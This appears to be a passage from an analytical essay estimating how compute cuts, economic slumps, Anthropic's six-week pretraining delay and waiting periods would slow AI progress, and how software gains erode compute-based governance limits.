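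The sixfold estimate depends partly on a poll of AI researchers about how much experiment compute matters, and most of its uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. The slowdown falls to about fivefold if the cut comes two years before AI can fully automate coding. The real slowdown might be somewhat larger than the model estimates, because the model treats AI development as one continuous training run. In practice, companies sometimes have to start from scratch, which would be especially slow with a tenth of the compute.

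### Why old training runs don't improve

Many models of AI progress multiply all the training compute a company has ever used by the efficiency of its latest software. In these models, a tenfold cut in current compute hardly changes the compute total, and software keeps improving, so progress slows by at most about half. This understates the slowdown because a new algorithm can't improve training that a company finished years ago.

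For example, suppose a company has used 100 units of training compute so far and uses another 100 each year. It then discovers an algorithm that is twice as efficient. To double its effective compute, the company has to use 50 more units with the new algorithm. That takes six months at its old rate, but five years after a tenfold cut. Multiplying the old total by two would wrongly treat this gain as immediate.

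After the cut, the company still has its best model and can use it for research. Dividing the company's past training by ten as well would be the opposite mistake, because it would imply that the model got much worse on the day of the cut.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

The effect is very different if a company interrupts only one kind of work. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei calls the delay very substantial because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). But *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's modelling found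 it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Anthropic recovers most of the six-week delay because its other research continues. If software efficiency improves sixfold a year and the company's compute grows fourfold, then after six weeks its software is about 1.23 times as efficient and it has 1.17 times as much compute. A training run that would have taken 90 days now takes 62, so it finishes two weeks late instead of six. With the same delay, a run that would have taken four and a half months finishes on its original date.

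Companies can also improve models they have already pretrained. Larsen, Lifland and Westover note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that Pachocki of OpenAI, who has proposed limits based partly on how well models predict text, acknowledges that these would not account for progress outside pretraining. However, a reader of StanislavKrym's post noted that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. If so, it is reducing more than one input, and the delay could be longer than the model's estimate.

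A shorter wait can cause a longer delay if it affects more of the research. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland predicts that if this continued until AI could do nearly all white-collar work, it would delay that point by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. The delays add up because the wait applies to every new model, although researchers can keep using the previous model during each wait.

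A weak economy is more like the tenfold cut than Anthropic's pause, though much milder. A company with less money has to cut back on chips, experiments, staff and AI agents all at once, so it has no spare resources to move from one to another.

### When lost time is regained

A company can catch up after a pause if it has kept doing work it can use later. The proposal in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) avoids blocking training, partly because a block would create an algorithmic overhang, a stock of better methods that the next training run can use all at once. The AI Futures Project notes that even if companies had to spend all their compute on serving customers, they might generate training data beforehand and save it, and their staff would keep finding cheaper ways to run models.

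A slump leaves a company with much less hardware for catching up. If its compute stops growing for two years and then returns to its old growth rate of 3.75-fold a year, it stays two years behind where it would have been. To return to the old trend, it would need a 14-fold increase in compute on top of that normal growth. If investors paid for sixfold annual growth after the slump, the company would take 5.6 years to reach the old trend, assuming that chipmakers could meet the demand after postponing new factories.

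Software can recover faster than hardware because the slump leaves easy ideas undiscovered. In the idea-production law, a lower A means faster growth for the same research effort. Once effort is back on its old trend, the remaining software gap (in logarithms) halves about every five months if β is 1 and software normally improves sixfold a year, or every nine months if β is 0.5. But if research effort stays two years behind, software will eventually settle two years behind too. In either case, anything that would have arrived during the slump is still delayed.

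Companies and countries that fall behind can also copy the leaders. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* from ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American ones. A recession in China might therefore cause little lasting delay there. But a recession in the United States would slow Chinese AI too, because Chinese companies would have fewer American discoveries to copy. A worldwide slump would slow the leaders as well, so copying them wouldn't make up for the lost time.

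### How software erodes limits on compute

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett mainly considers whether governments that might want to restrain AI will still be able to. The system he considers would ban training runs above a certain size, gather large numbers of chips into monitored data centres and track new chips. It relies on dangerous models needing too much compute to train in secret.

Software progress weakens such limits by reducing the compute a dangerous model needs. Governments have to lower the limit once such a model fits within it, and eventually a group of chips too small for anyone to monitor may be enough. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If memory were not a problem, a model that needs 100,000 GPUs today would need only one after 10.5 years at the slowest rate, or 2.8 years at the fastest. Governments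 can lower a limit again, but Barnett considers it almost impossible to reverse an algorithmic discovery.

Barnett therefore thinks governments would probably need to restrict some research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. Verifying compliance would be difficult, though the small number of people who can currently advance frontier AI would help. It would become much harder if AI systems could do the research, since they could keep discovering better algorithms using the chips that governments still allowed companies to use.

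Like a legal limit on training, a shortage of money constrains companies less as better software reduces the compute they need. But a slump can also slow the research that produces the software. If software kept improving sixfold a year, the hardware needed would fall from 100,000 GPUs to one in 6.4 years. If research effort stayed constant and β were 0.5, that would take about 350 years. If AI did all the research and λ were also 0.5, it would again take 6.4 years, even if companies bought new chips only to replace old ones.
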